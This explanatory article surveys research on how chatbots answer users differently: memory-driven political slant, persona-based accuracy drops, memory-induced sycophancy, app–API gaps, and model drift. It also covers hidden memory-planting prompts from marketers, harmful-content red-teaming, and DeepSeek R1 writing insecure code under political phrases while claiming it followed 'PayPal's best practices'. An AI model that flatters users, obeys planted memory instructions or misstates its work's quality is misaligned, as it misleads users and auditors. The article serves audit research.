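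The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasized. A voter who saw only their own answer would have had little reason to suspect that a neighbor's was different.

The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users in the same states from November 11 to 14 (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, 2026). The difference between answers with and without memory again exceeded random variation, this time by 0.16 standard deviations. The pull toward the user's own party was 0.08 standard deviations, close to the first estimate, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.07).

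In the repeat, the researchers also found a change with no obvious link to memory. When participants asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Seventeen of these came with memory on and 17 with it off, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had changed how it answered everyone. They could not tell whether the cause was the end of the election or the past tense of the question. The equal counts do not rule out an effect of memory, because with about 308 answers in each setting, chance could hide a true difference of three or four percentage points.

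All of these results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data.

### Separating memory from random variation

ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so one answer with memory on and one with it off would probably differ even if memory had no effect. Comparing two answers from the same setting shows how much difference to expect from chance.

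Suppose that answers to a question with memory off score either −1 or +1, with equal probability. Two such answers differ by 0 points half the time and by 2 points the other half, or 1 point on average. Suppose also that memory raises every score by half a point, to −0.5 or +1.5. An answer with memory on then differs from one with memory off by 1.25 points on average. A researcher with only one answer from each setting might attribute the whole difference to memory, although two answers with memory off already differ by 1 point on average.

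The calculation is exact with squared differences. If the scores of repeated answers have a variance of σ² in both settings and memory shifts the average score by δ, the mean squared difference is 2σ² between answers from the same setting and 2σ² + δ² between answers from different settings. Subtracting the first from the second leaves δ². In the example, σ² is 1 and δ is 0.5, so the two figures are 2 and 2.25.

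The example also shows why memory's true effect on individual answers could be larger than the audit's 0.12 standard deviations. There, memory moved every score by 0.5 points, but the average difference rose by only 0.25 because random variation sometimes offset the shift.

The 0.10 figure is also an average, so it could mean that every answer moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, or that one answer in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move. The second would matter much more to the people affected.

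Neither figure shows that anyone changed their vote, that the personalized answers were less accurate, or that OpenAI intended the slant. The participants were volunteers in five states willing to install research software. The AI judges may have political leanings, but a constant leaning would affect both settings equally and largely cancel out in the comparison. Still, a small slant could reach many people. CITP Blog cites surveys in which 8 to 40 percent of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the survey asked.

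### Opposite shifts that cancel out

An average can hide a change that affects few requests by diluting it. It can also hide personalization that affects every request, if the personalization shifts answers for different groups in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant answers questions from 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and its answers lean slightly Democratic when memory is off.

| Group | Average score, memory off | Average score, memory on | Shift |
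|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Democrats | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| 100 Republicans | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| All 200 users | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Each group now gets answers closer to its own views, which has opened a gap of 0.20 points between the groups. The overall average and the average distance from neutral have not changed, and the latter is 0.50 in both columns. If 60 percent of the users were Democrats, the overall average would move by only 0.02 points. Collecting more answers would not reveal the gap, because the overall average is almost the same.

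The Princeton researchers avoided this problem by measuring movement toward each participant's own side. On that scale, both groups in the table move by +0.10. But this method works only if the researcher knows which trait matters and has recorded it for each user. Comparing each account with itself, as in the 0.12 figure, can detect a shift without that information, but it doesn't show who moved in which direction.

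In the repeat audit, ChatGPT's answers became slightly more neutral after the election, with the average distance from neutral across all questions falling from 0.71 to 0.66 points. Someone who tracked only that average would have reported an improvement and missed the differences that memory was still causing.

### Experiments that supply the details directly

Real accounts contain many details, so researchers can't easily tell which of them changed an answer. They can control for this by writing the user's details themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country.

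Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B in which questions came with a short biography of the user. All three models were less accurate when the biography suggested less education, and the largest drops came when the user was also not a native English speaker. Claude refused a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated Russian user, but answered it correctly for a highly educated one. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a benchmark run without biographies could miss lower accuracy for particular users.

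*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with memory. The researchers gave models varied user profiles along with descriptions of emotional situations whose correct interpretation did not depend on the user. They report that several high-performing models interpreted the situations more accurately for users with advantaged profiles.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared real user sessions with the kind of test that most benchmarks use. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through stateless calls, in which the model receives one question and no history.

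The real sessions produced more varied recommendations than the stateless calls on all nine questions that asked for them. When the prompt asked for companies, the stateless calls recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the real sessions. On one medical question from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, users between them received all four possible answers. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose benchmark questions whose answers already varied, so answers to most questions would probably vary less.

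This comparison shows that stateless tests can misrepresent what users see, but it does not isolate the effect of memory. A consumer app also has its own system prompt and tools, and either could change which companies it recommends. The Princeton design isolates that effect better because it switches memory on and off within the same product and account.

Wang and colleagues also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, giving the model either an invented profile or old chats from other people. The range of scores was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini with simulated chat histories gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless attempts. Some of these answers would have appeared by chance in another ten stateless attempts, so 23 percent is an upper estimate of the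 histories' effect.

### Personalization that the answer does not mention

Users might notice personalization when an answer mentions their details. In a clumsy example from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked to define GDP brought up the user's age and tight budget as an intern. But personalization can affect a chatbot's answers even when they don't mention the user's information, according to a study by Chang and Chen (2026) cited by CITP Blog.

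*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) provides a possible example from programming. The researchers gave models a persona along with a coding problem and searched the reasoning and the final response for traces of it. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the response than in the reasoning, while greetings that reflected the persona were 46.2 points more common in the response. Mentioning a nationality in the reasoning does not prove that it changed the code, but someone who read only the response would often have missed the mention.

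An operator can also instruct a model to personalize its answers without stating what it knows about the user. The system prompt for the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026) told a chatbot to adapt its content, tone and suggestions in this way, but also required it to name in its reasoning the personal details it used. Without access to that reasoning, an investigator would have to infer those details from the answers.

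Asking a model what it has stored about a user can miss the guesses it relies on in other tasks. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that models make cautious claims about a user when asked directly, with errors of 1 to 5 percent, but rely much more on guesses when they store information or personalize a task. Only 24 to 31 percent of their claims about users had a basis in the evidence.

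Researchers with access to a model's internals can trace some of these effects. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that contained an indirect demographic cue with matched neutral ones. In five models, an internal signal correlated with the resulting changes in recommendations, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Removing the signal often reduced the cue's influence more than instructing the model to ignore demographics did.

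When several cues appeared together, the model's internal signals for them were mostly additive, but the resulting changes in its output were not. An auditor who tested age, region and occupation separately could therefore misjudge how the model would treat a person with a particular combination of them.

### Memory and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. Most tests for it put the user's opinion in the prompt, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers cases where the opinion comes from an earlier conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the resulting failure as one where a stored belief or trait leads the assistant to side with the user on a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer.

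In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models requests for advice about personal conflicts, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. An automated judge checked whether each answer pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

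Adding a memory profile summarizing the student's conversations increased excessive agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Llama became 25 percent more agreeable when it received the full conversations instead of a summary.

As a control, Jain and colleagues also gave the models synthetic conversations that did not come from any of the students. Agreement still rose by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect came from having a long conversation in the input, regardless of its content. Switching memory on or off changes both the user details and the amount of text the model receives, and a test with unrelated text can help separate the two effects.

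The study also had students rate how closely political explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, the small pull in the Princeton audit could be the average of a larger pull for users whose politics are easy to infer and almost none for the others.

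*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with giving the model the earlier chats themselves. Across five models, the memory systems caused more sycophancy, and the step that extracts memories from conversations contributed substantially. A company could make its assistant more sycophantic by summarizing past chats differently, without changing the model or the system prompt.

The problem appears widespread, but its size depends on the model. In tests of 13 models, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that profiles and retrieved memories lowered scores for resisting sycophancy by 61.7 percent on average. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether a model leaves out personal facts when it should. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4 percent with the user's full history and 71.0 percent with a written memory, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the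 written memory. Results from one model and memory system may therefore not hold after an operator replaces either.

### Memories planted by outsiders

People other than the user and the operator can also try to write to an assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this for marketing. Their websites had buttons to summarize a page with AI, but the request each button sent included hidden text asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

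These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many users clicked or how many assistants then gave biased advice. It notes that effectiveness varied between products and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

A successful attempt would create a slice that is hard to find. The affected users would be whoever clicked, with no shared region, employer or plan. Their answers would change only when they asked about the company's kind of product, perhaps weeks later.

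A planted memory can also look harmless. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes experiments in which a saved style preference led models to omit safety information from later answers to unrelated questions. The preference could come from the model's own notes or from outside content. A filter that looks for brand names or suspicious commands would not be designed to block a note saying that the user likes short answers.

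### Three causes of a difference between users

A model may answer two users differently because of its own inferences about them, something an outsider inserted, or a rule set by the operator. The Princeton comparison shows whether memory contributes to the difference. It cannot distinguish an inference stored in memory from a planted entry, because switching memory off should remove both.

Reading the saved memories may help, and Microsoft advises users to delete any they do not remember creating. But if assistants create over 95 percent of memories without being asked, an unfamiliar entry is usually not a sign of tampering. A false entry is also weak evidence of tampering, since models often guess. An investigator would need to know which conversation, file or web page produced each entry.

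They could also remove one suspicious entry and ask the question again several times. *ConMem* (2026) similarly compares the answer with and without a single memory, then labels the change as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The labels matter because users want much of this personalization.

An operator's rule tied to the account would still apply with memory off. If a rule made a model refuse requests from one law firm's accounts more often, the firm's lawyers would be refused at the same rate with memory on or off. An auditor who only compared the two settings would find nothing wrong.

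The comparison would detect an operator's rule that works through memory, such as an instruction to use stored details in a certain way, but the result would look much like the model's own inference.

| Cause of the difference | Does it disappear with memory off? |
|---|---|
| Model's inference from stored memories | Yes |
| Model's inference from name or location | Not necessarily |
| Entry an outsider planted in memory | Yes |
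| Operator's rule about how to use memory | Usually |
| Operator's rule tied to the account | No |

When answers still differ with memory off, the cause may be user details rather than a rule set by the operator. CITP Blog points out that models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even then. The two causes can also combine, as in ChatGPT's age prediction, where the operator's rule depends on the age inferred for the user.

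An auditor looking for account rules would have to compare answers from different accounts, all with memory off. In the Princeton data, this would mean comparing Democrats' and Republicans' memory-off answers within each state, since participants in different states asked about different candidates. A consistent gap would suggest a cause other than saved memories, and the auditor could then test whether the gap depended on the name, the location or the account itself.

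## Outside tests by topic, interface and date

Audits inside real users' accounts need volunteers willing to share their answers. Outsiders can also run their own paired tests, changing the interface, the date, the language or a phrase in the prompt. Researchers published several large tests like this in 2025 and 2026. Most showed differences, but the researchers could rarely explain them.

### Political phrases and insecure code

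The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025 and published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without DeepSeek's own software around it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1 this way to test whether politically sensitive phrases affect the code it writes.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. The researchers combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which included a phrase about whom or what the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

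Without a trigger phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

In one example, R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments. When the researchers added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote a version that had secret values written directly into it, handled users' data insecurely and was not valid code. R1 still claimed to have followed "PayPal's best practices".

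In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application in a prompt that mentioned the Uyghurs and contained several other triggers. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition of the test produced a site with severe flaws. Sites that R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

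The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each phrase was tested with only 250 answers. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from about 250 answers, chance would produce a rise this large for about one phrase in 100, so a set of 120 phrases could easily include one. But chance would be no more likely to produce such a rise for the politically sensitive phrases, which CrowdStrike expected to matter, than for the others. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

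An AI judge scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person checked the judge by scoring 85 random answers on the same scale, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Because the 85 answers averaged less than one for each of the 121 phrases, the check could not show whether the judge was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. R1's displayed reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model with no filter around it, so the refusals must come from the weights.

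An ordinary coding benchmark would miss both effects because its questions rarely say who will use the code. Even if 1 percent of the questions mentioned Tibet, an 8.2-point rise on those questions would raise the overall rate by only 0.08 points. A customer would notice a refusal at once but could use insecure code for years if it appeared to work.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". R1 could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association could have made its code less secure. Researchers call this kind of side effect *emergent misalignment*. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

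The results are averages over many answers, so a trigger phrase does not make every answer insecure. The tested model dates from January 2025, and a tester would have to repeat the experiment on each model DeepSeek has trained since.

### The app and the API

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that developers use to build products on it, because they can automate the tests. Most people use a chat app. Although app users are not a small group, comparing the app with the API matters for finding narrow changes, because a tester who uses only the API will miss any change that the operator makes only in the app.

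The largest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions from nine benchmarks. The researchers submitted each question through the app and the API within seconds of each other, and repeated the whole procedure five times. Two of them, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo, had worked on the earlier comparison of stateless calls with real users' sessions. This time the team used new accounts with memory off, so saved history could not explain a difference.

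All seven systems were less accurate in the app than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Answers were also less consistent in the app, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

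Some gaps were much larger. One sycophancy test uses Reddit posts that ask whether the writer was in the wrong, along with versions rewritten to reverse who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the app, so a researcher who relied on the API would have badly underestimated how often the app sides with users regardless of fault.

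Models sometimes scored higher in the app than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5 percent through the API and 93.9 percent in the app, while GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 and 90.8 percent, so the two models' order was reversed in the app. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings agreed least when the scores were close.

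Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the app's behavior through the API by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly for five of the systems. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the app's but barely changed the accuracy gap. The average absolute gap was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Changing the settings that control randomness did not significantly change accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight trials.

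The remaining gap could come from a part of the app that outsiders cannot see or change, or from a different model. Companies rarely disclose exactly which version produces each answer in an app, so the researchers matched versions as closely as they could from names and documentation. They also tested only one subscription plan per company and used standard benchmark questions, which are shorter and tidier than most real conversations.

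In the Canadian *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), an automated tester tried to obtain harmful content over the course of a conversation. It succeeded in 62 percent of attempts through ChatGPT's API and 38 percent in the app. The app's extra safeguards seem the obvious explanation for the difference.

But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the safeguards or the model had made the app safer. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, an intermediary that may pass requests to other hosts, which could also explain the difference.

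### Stricter answers on sensitive topics

The difference between a chatbot's app and API answers can depend heavily on the topic. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, asked five chatbots 30 suicide-related questions, each 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question. An AI classifier judged whether each answer gave the specific information requested or instead refused, gave only general safety language or pointed the person to a crisis service.

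| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% | 31.7 points |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% | 20.2 points |

A direct answer can be the right one when the risk is low. For high-risk questions, the gap was about twice the overall figure, so the average understated it where it mattered most. A company that built a counseling product on one of these APIs could not assume that its customers would be as well protected as they would be in the chatbot's own app.

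The evidence about other sensitive topics is less clear. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) compared the app and API versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 on 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other contentious subjects. They counted refusals, warnings and evasive answers as moderation, and concluded that the apps consistently moderate content more strictly, but this result depends largely on who judged the responses.

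| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 18 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The human annotators' results could easily have occurred by chance if the app and API were equally strict, and GPT-4o's probably could have too. Only Claude Haiku's judgments show a clear gap between app and API for both products. A separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, found the ChatGPT app far stricter than its API but the Gemini app less strict than its API, flagging 78 percent of the Gemini app's answers and 89 percent of the API's.

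The answers also differed in length, which may have confused the judges. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the app as in the API, leaving more room for information and warnings. The inputs were not quite identical, because a shared instruction went into the system prompt in the API but into the user's message in the app. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English statements, collected answers for one week and included no harmless questions as a control. They could not determine whether the differences came from policy or from technical constraints.

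Whether the app or the API is safer can depend on the model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every reply. With GPT-4o, harmful behavior such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API.

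### The same name on a different date

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a result can become outdated within weeks. They compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with results from SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had used the same opening prompts in mid-August. Both tested the endpoints (API addresses for particular models) "gpt-5-chat-latest" and "chatgpt-4o-latest", and both used GPT-5 to grade the conversations.

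In August, the GPT-5 endpoint showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing with a delusion or suggesting professional help. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, while the GPT-4o endpoint had barely changed. A change in grading is an unlikely cause, because it would probably have affected both models.

The word "latest" in the endpoint's name suggests that OpenAI could have pointed it to a newer version, so the reversal does not show that a fixed version of GPT-5 changed its behavior. Still, an auditor who recorded only the name would have been wrong about the endpoint's behavior two months later. Different teams ran the tests in August and October, and the comparison covers only 14 opening prompts. In the main study, the two human graders agreed only moderately on individual replies.

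Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing for safety is "practically for naught" when the product can change the next day, because their own results for GPT-4o stayed much the same. An old audit can still be right, but nobody can know that without repeating at least part of it.

A harder test is whether a model's behavior changes under a name that is supposed to refer to a fixed version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as investors and decide how much money to put into a startup. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied. Facchini ran the test on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on September 14, 2025, and again exactly one year later, with 5,400 calls each time. The prompts in the two runs were identical, character for character.

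The model gave more money to founders from elite universities on both dates, but this advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, but that difference had disappeared a year later.

Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. So there is reasonable evidence that some biases changed, but much less evidence about which ones.

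Facchini repeated the test after another five weeks to see how much the results vary over a short time. GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, but the advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same model name. During the second Claude run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18, which may point to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. With one repetition per model, Facchini could not estimate how much two runs normally differ.

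The 2025 evidence is also limited because Facchini's software did not record which model the server reported using. The only evidence of the model's identity is the code that sent the requests. Even with that record, no one could tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or changed the equipment, filters or settings around it.

Replacing a model openly can also make an audit misleading. Facchini compared four models from 2025 with their successors. All 16 test runs in this part of the study showed an advantage for elite founders, but the advantage sometimes changed form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite founders' advantage fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported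 that the bias had mostly disappeared.

Facchini also examined what six companies promise about changes to their models. The notice they promised before retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes the configuration of its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but the documentation doesn't date these changes. By contrast, employers in New York City can rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year.

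Facchini recommends repeating audits when a model changes rather than at fixed intervals. This would work when a company announces that it is replacing a model, but only regular testing could catch an unannounced change. The results also suggest that an old audit can remain partly useful. A company relying on the 2025 audit of GPT-4.1 would still have been right about the largest bias, but wrong about the bias toward French names.

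Repeated tests need to report each topic separately. During the Canadian audit, Google released a new version of Gemini Flash, so Steel and colleagues ran their API test on both versions. The overall success rate for obtaining harmful content rose only from 58 to 62 percent. The rate for self-harm fell from 10 of 12 attempts to 4 of 12, while the rate for bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These samples are small, but the opposite shifts largely canceled out in the average, as they can for groups of users.

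### Language and location

Steel and colleagues ran their tests with the same targets in English and French, and most products behaved similarly in both. In ChatGPT's app, for example, the tester succeeded in 33 percent of attempts in English and 43 percent in French. Chance could explain that difference with samples of this size.

The new Gemini version was the exception. Through its API, the tester succeeded in 77 percent of English attempts and 47 percent of French ones. Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise. But they compared the two languages in eight settings, with 30 attempts per language, and noise alone would produce a gap this large in at least one setting about one time in eight. The older Gemini version had shown almost no difference, with 57 percent in English and 60 percent in French, so testing both languages before the update would have given no reason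 to expect a problem.

Software can detect language from the text itself, but a rule that targets users by location, such as those in France, would more likely depend on their network address or the country on their account. A tester in Montreal who wrote in French would not activate such a rule. Similarly, CrowdStrike's researchers mentioned Tibet in their prompts but did not send requests from there.

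Local laws can lead companies to vary their products by location. Steel and colleagues note that ChatGPT users in Italy must verify their age within 60 days of a request or lose some features, because of local data protection rules. Anthropic uses app-store laws in certain US states to enforce its minimum age more actively there. Auditors know where to look for these differences because they are documented, but an undocumented one would be easy to miss in the interface comparisons, since Wang and colleagues sent every request from one network and Lipphardt and colleagues sent theirs from California. Lipphardt and colleagues did compare moderation across languages and locations in an earlier study.

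To isolate the effect of location, a tester would have to ask the same question in the same language from several countries. They would also have to vary the network address and the account's registered country separately, because a targeting rule could use either one.

### From a difference to its cause

A well-designed outside test can show that a model behaves differently under two conditions. It can also rule out some explanations for the difference, depending on what the tester controls.

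| Difference | What the test ruled out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 writes less secure code after political phrases (CrowdStrike) | Filters in DeepSeek's app and API | Political training, other training data, or intent |
| Chat apps score lower than APIs (Wang and colleagues) | Saved memory and different test dates | Another model version, hidden instructions, routing or filters |
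| ChatGPT's app resists harmful requests better than its API (Steel and colleagues) | Earlier conversations on the account | A different model, added safeguards, or both |
| A GPT-5 endpoint reverses its behavior (Kirgis and colleagues) | Different opening prompts | A new version, new settings, or differences between the two teams' tests |
| GPT-4.1 shows different biases a year later (Facchini) | Any change to the prompts | Changes in serving, a replaced model, or unusual variation between runs |

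CrowdStrike came closest to finding a cause because it had the weights and could test the model without the product's other layers. It could trace the behavior to the model, but not to a particular training step or a decision by anyone at DeepSeek. Outsiders don't have the weights for products such as ChatGPT and Claude, where several layers could produce the same result.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that apps are stricter on politics and religion because companies worry about their reputations. That is plausible, but a filter that was less accurate on those topics could produce the same pattern even if no one had decided to treat them differently.

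An auditor who found worse answers in one region or for one customer could not tell from the answers alone whether the company had made a deliberate choice, an engineer had made a mistake, or the affected accounts had landed in an A/B test. In 2025, users noticed faults in how Anthropic was serving Claude, but only Anthropic's engineers could trace the causes.

Outside tests can still help people ask the company a more precise question. Steel and colleagues began with a difference in safety between ChatGPT's app and its API, then found that the app was mostly serving GPT-5.3-mini. OpenAI could use its records to explain why those accounts received that model and who approved the choice.

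## Sampling and audit designs that can find a small affected group

The researchers who compared ChatGPT's app with its API, or R1's code with and without political phrases, were looking for a particular difference. An auditor who suspects a targeted change but does not know whom it affects has to decide which accounts, topics and hours to test, and that choice can matter more than the size of the budget.

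### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the accounts into groups (strata) and takes a chosen number from each. The auditor can oversample groups where a targeted change seems likely or would do the most harm, such as hospitals or journalists, by taking more than a proportional share from them.

Suppose an assistant has one million accounts in 200 equal groups of 5,000. A targeted change affects 300 accounts, all in one group. These are 0.03 percent of all accounts but 6 percent of that group. The auditor can check 1,000 accounts and would recognize any affected account among them.

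A simple random sample of 1,000 accounts has a 26 percent chance of including at least one affected account. If the auditor instead divides the 1,000 checks among ten suspected groups, with 100 accounts in each, and the right group is among the ten, the chance is 1 − 0.94^100, or 99.8 percent.

If the affected group is not among the ten, the chance of finding it is zero. Ten groups picked at random would include it only 5 percent of the time, so an auditor with no real grounds for suspicion would do far better with a simple random sample. Concentrating the budget is better only if the auditor is more than about 26 percent sure that the list includes the affected group. A less confident auditor can divide the budget.

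| How the auditor uses 1,000 checks | Chance of a hit if the list is right | Chance if the list is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all accounts | 26% | 26% |
| 5 from each of the 200 groups | 27% | 27% |
| 100 from each of ten suspected groups | 99.8% | 0% |
| 50 from each of the ten, 500 from the other groups | 95% | 15% |

Spreading the checks evenly over every group barely improves the chance of a hit, which rises from 95.0 to 95.5 percent even with 10,000 checks, or 50 per group. It helps more by making the hits easier to recognize. Both this sample and a random one would include about three affected accounts, which are easy to overlook among 10,000 results but make up 6 percent of the results from their own group. A random sample would also contain about 50 accounts from each group here, so an auditor who recorded each account's group could make the same comparison. Stratifying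 matters more when group sizes differ, because the random sample would include only about five accounts from a group of 500.

In practice, the auditor's checker makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 70 percent of affected accounts and 1 percent of the others. With 50 accounts checked per group, about 18 unaffected groups would have two or more flags by chance, and the affected group would have at least two about 73 percent of the time. The auditor could then check 200 more accounts in each group with two or more flags, or about 3,800 in total. If the affected group is among them, it would produce about ten flags in this round, compared with about two in each of the others.

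This method depends on grouping the accounts by something related to the targeting rule. If the auditor grouped them by region and the rule selected them by employer, the 300 accounts could be spread across all 200 groups, and checking any ten groups would work no better than a random sample. The method also requires a list of accounts and their attributes, which normally only the company has. The argument for it is mathematical, and none of the incidents described earlier were discovered this way.

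### Paired tests that change one attribute

Outsiders can run a paired test without a list of accounts, because they need only two versions of the same request. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), for example, examines how a saved memory affects the sources an AI agent cites. It compares ten conditions, one with no memory and nine with a single saved sentence. Some of these sentences state the user's political party, while others give an occupation that leans toward one party in the United States, such as college professor or real estate broker.

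As a placebo, the auditor gives the agent a one-sentence memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. This shows how much the answers change when the agent has any memory at all. If this memory shifted the citations as much as a memory of the user's political party did, the auditor could not attribute the shift to politics.

Paired tests can cover any topic or personal trait that the auditor can put into the request. They need only about 16 requests per version to detect a fall in the success rate from 80 to 30 percent. But the auditor has to guess which attribute matters, and changing one attribute at a time can miss a rule with several conditions.

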